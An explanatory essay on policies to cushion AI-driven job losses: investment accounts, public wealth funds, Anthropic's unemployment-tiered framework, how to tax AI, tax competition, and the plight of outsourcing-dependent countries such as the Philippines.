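If profits grow while wages shrink, people who own shares lose less than people who live only on their wages. In 2025 Congress created investment accounts for children, with $1,000 from the government for each child born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic wants to extend the accounts to adults in occupations exposed to AI and to let the accounts, which can currently hold only index funds, hold stakes in AI companies.

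Such accounts grow slowly. At a return of 7% a year, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 in 18 years, which would replace a typical worker's pay for less than a month. Anthropic concedes that the accounts cannot make up for job losses that come soon. Buying shares in AI companies specifically would also be risky. If cheap open-weight models pushed down prices, the benefits of AI would go to its users, and the shares could fall just as jobs disappeared.

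A public wealth fund owns assets on behalf of everybody. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Economists have found no fall in overall employment, though more people work part-time. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed that large companies hand over 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, to a fund that would pay every adult.

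The difficulty is building a large enough fund. A fund that pays out 3% of its value each year would need to hold $1.5 trillion to provide $45 billion annually. Norway's fund is larger than that, but it took three decades of oil revenue to build and serves fewer than six million people. A 10% stake in an AI company worth $1 trillion would provide $3 billion a year at the same payout rate.

State ownership of shares in AI companies does not raise the price of AI, so it does little harm to a country's competitiveness unless investors fear that the state will take more. It may speed up the race, because a government whose citizens receive dividends from AI companies would lose money by restraining them. In 2025 the United States took a stake of about 10% in Intel, a strategic chipmaker.

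### What the AI companies propose

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls lasting job loss "undesirable and dangerous" but considers it a real possibility, because AI replicates human thinking so broadly. He sees policy mainly as a way to buy time. He wants better statistics, wage insurance, and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. He accepts that these measures would make the economy less efficient, because he expects AI's productivity gains to outweigh the loss. If demand for labour fell permanently, he would add a basic income, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax.

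The framework that Anthropic published with the essay ties the measures to unemployment:

| US unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts, wage insurance, tax credits for keeping workers, training grants |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for the worst-hit industries, basic payments to people without benefits, rules on the pace of displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, new taxes, possibly a basic income or public wealth fund |

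A fixed plan could spare Congress a long argument in the middle of a crisis. But the unemployment rate is a poor trigger, because pay can fall sharply while few people are out of work, as in one version of Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. Anthropic recognises the problem and wants governments to watch wages and labour-force participation too, but proposes no thresholds for them. The threshold for the top tier is also high. If the historical peak means 1933, when a quarter of the workforce was unemployed, even the 20% unemployment Amodei has warned of would not reach it.

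Anthropic has an obvious interest in the answer. Its customers save money partly by employing fewer people, and a forecast that AI will replace office workers also serves as advertising. That forecast has shifted. Fortune notes that Amodei suggested in May that people would keep the last tenth of a job and become ten times as productive, a month before he returned to the possibility of lasting losses. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost of the measures the framework recommends for now. Levies on AI use appear only in the top tier, among ideas that the company is "not yet ready to advocate", and the company promises to pay a fair share but doesn't specify a rate.

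However, some of the proposals would hurt Anthropic. If unemployment reached 10%, it would support regulation to slow displacement, which would reduce its sales. It insists that any such rule cover every firm. That condition is convenient for Anthropic, but the company is right that a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others.

Anthropic committed $200 million alongside the essay, though Fortune (2026) found few details of how it would spend the money. Around the same time, President Trump spoke of "giving back something to the public". Brookings describes a wider debate that includes more generous unemployment insurance, public wealth funds and a tax on tokens, the fragments of text AI companies use to calculate customers' bills.

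### Why the tax base matters

Suppose the government paid $30,000 a year to 1.5 million people, as many as the missing white-collar jobs. The bill would be $45 billion. By the writer Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, so the payments would take 45% of it. The rate is much lower on a broader base:

| What the government taxes | Approximate size per year | Rate needed for $45 billion |
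|---|---|---|
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $100 billion | 45% |
| Investment by four big technology companies | $650 billion | 7% |
| Profits of all US companies | $4 trillion | 1.1% |
| US consumer spending | $21 trillion | 0.2% |

AI companies spend most of the $100 billion in revenue on compute, staff and research, so a 45% levy on it would exceed any plausible profit. They would have to raise prices by about 80% to keep the same income per sale after the levy. Customers would then use less AI, and the levy would bring in less than $45 billion. A tax that strongly deters automation cannot also pay for generous relief, because it raises money only from the automation that still happens.

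A tax on investment would raise the sum at a tolerable rate but slow the building of data centres, where the American advantage over China is greatest. Taxes on all profits or all consumption would barely affect the race, but many voters would consider it unfair to make a bakery and its customers pay for the effects of AI. However, a tax on AI companies alone would miss other businesses that gain from AI, such as a bank that replaces its clerks.

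The contrast grows as more people need help. In the extreme scenario, unemployment in 2030 is 11.9%, which means about 13.5 million more people out of work than at a rate of 4%. Paying each of them $30,000 would cost $405 billion, four times the two companies' revenue in July. But the economy in that scenario is almost a third larger than it would have been without AI, and the payments would take only about 4% of the extra output. The country could easily afford them if it taxed those gains.

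Economists disagree about whether existing taxes would raise enough to support displaced workers. Bill Gates proposed a robot tax in 2017 to replace the income tax that these workers no longer pay. Rebelo and colleagues reject this argument because automation raises output and total tax revenue in their model. Anthropic's framework stresses that the United States taxes labour much more heavily than capital, so its revenue would shrink as a share of the economy if income moved from wages to profits. Both can be right, because revenue could rise in dollars and still fall short of the cost of supporting many more people. A modest rise in taxes on capital would then close the gap.

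### Competition over taxes

Governments compete for AI companies and data centres, and a tax that one imposes alone may drive them away, depending on what it taxes. Suppose an AI company sells services worth $10 billion, $6 billion of them to American customers, and runs all its computing in the United States. A 10% levy on services computed in the country would cost it $1 billion. If moving to Canada cost half that, the company would go, and the United States would lose both the revenue and the data centres. A 10% levy on sales to American customers would raise $600 million wherever the computers were, and the company could avoid it only by giving up those customers.

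Taxes on digital services show that the second method works. Since 2020 Britain has charged large search engines, social media and online marketplaces 2% of the revenue they earn from British users. The tax raised roughly £800 million in 2024–25. Google responded by adding a 2% fee to advertisements shown in Britain. If AI companies passed on a tax in the same way, the fee would slightly discourage their customers from replacing workers, so a government that wanted to slow displacement would have no reason to object.

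The Anthropic framework mentions revenue, tokens and compute as ways to measure AI use, and a levy on each has a different flaw. A levy on revenue misses a bank that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own chips. A levy on tokens could cover that bank if the bank kept honest records, but it would charge the same for a trivial answer as for one that replaces an hour of a lawyer's work. Compute is harder to hide, but a levy on all of it would also fall on research and so reduce a country's lead in models. Exempting research would solve that problem but create an incentive to describe ordinary use as research.

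A levy on domestic use of AI still raises exporters' costs. Governments could refund it on exports, as most countries do with value-added tax, but then it would not protect workers in export industries.

Retaliation is a bigger threat than relocation. Canada abandoned its digital services tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. India had dropped its levy on online advertising three months earlier. A country that taxes American AI may therefore keep its customers but lose access to the American market for its steel or cars.

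To stop undercutting each other on tax, about 140 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules. Amodei suggests that democracies coordinate support for their economies, because a jobs crisis in one can spread to others. He leaves China out of this coalition for now, so Chinese exporters could still undercut countries that jointly taxed automation.

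### Countries that lose jobs but host no AI companies

About 1.8 million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other outsourced office jobs, much of it for American companies, and the country has no large AI company to tax. If an American airline replaces a Manila call centre with an AI system from California, the Philippines loses the wages, and the profits are made and taxed in the United States.

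Even a levy on domestic use would not help much, because the airline uses the AI in America. Suppose 300,000 Filipino workers lost their jobs and the government paid each of them $3,000 a year, at a cost of $900 million. If people and companies in the Philippines spent $500 million a year on AI, a 10% levy would raise $50 million, less than 6% of that cost. The levy works better for a country whose own banks and shops replace workers with AI, because the job losses and the taxable use then occur in the same country.

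International tax reform has overlooked cases where an airline in one country uses AI to replace a call centre in another. Countries negotiated a plan through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that would have moved part of the largest companies' taxable profits to the countries where their customers are. It never took effect, and it would have favoured the airline's country over the call centre's. A rule that allocated profits by where jobs were lost would need an accepted way to determine which losses AI caused, and even the United States does not have one for its own workers.

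Poorer countries also have less social protection to build on. Only 52% of the world's people have any form of it, according to International Labour Organization figures that Anthropic cites. Governments in these countries could prepare by extending payment systems before they need them and by using cheap AI to develop industries that serve customers at home. For large losses, they would depend on aid or a share of taxes that richer countries collect. No country that hosts a frontier laboratory has offered to share these taxes, although unrest in the Philippines would deprive the United States of an ally in its rivalry with China.
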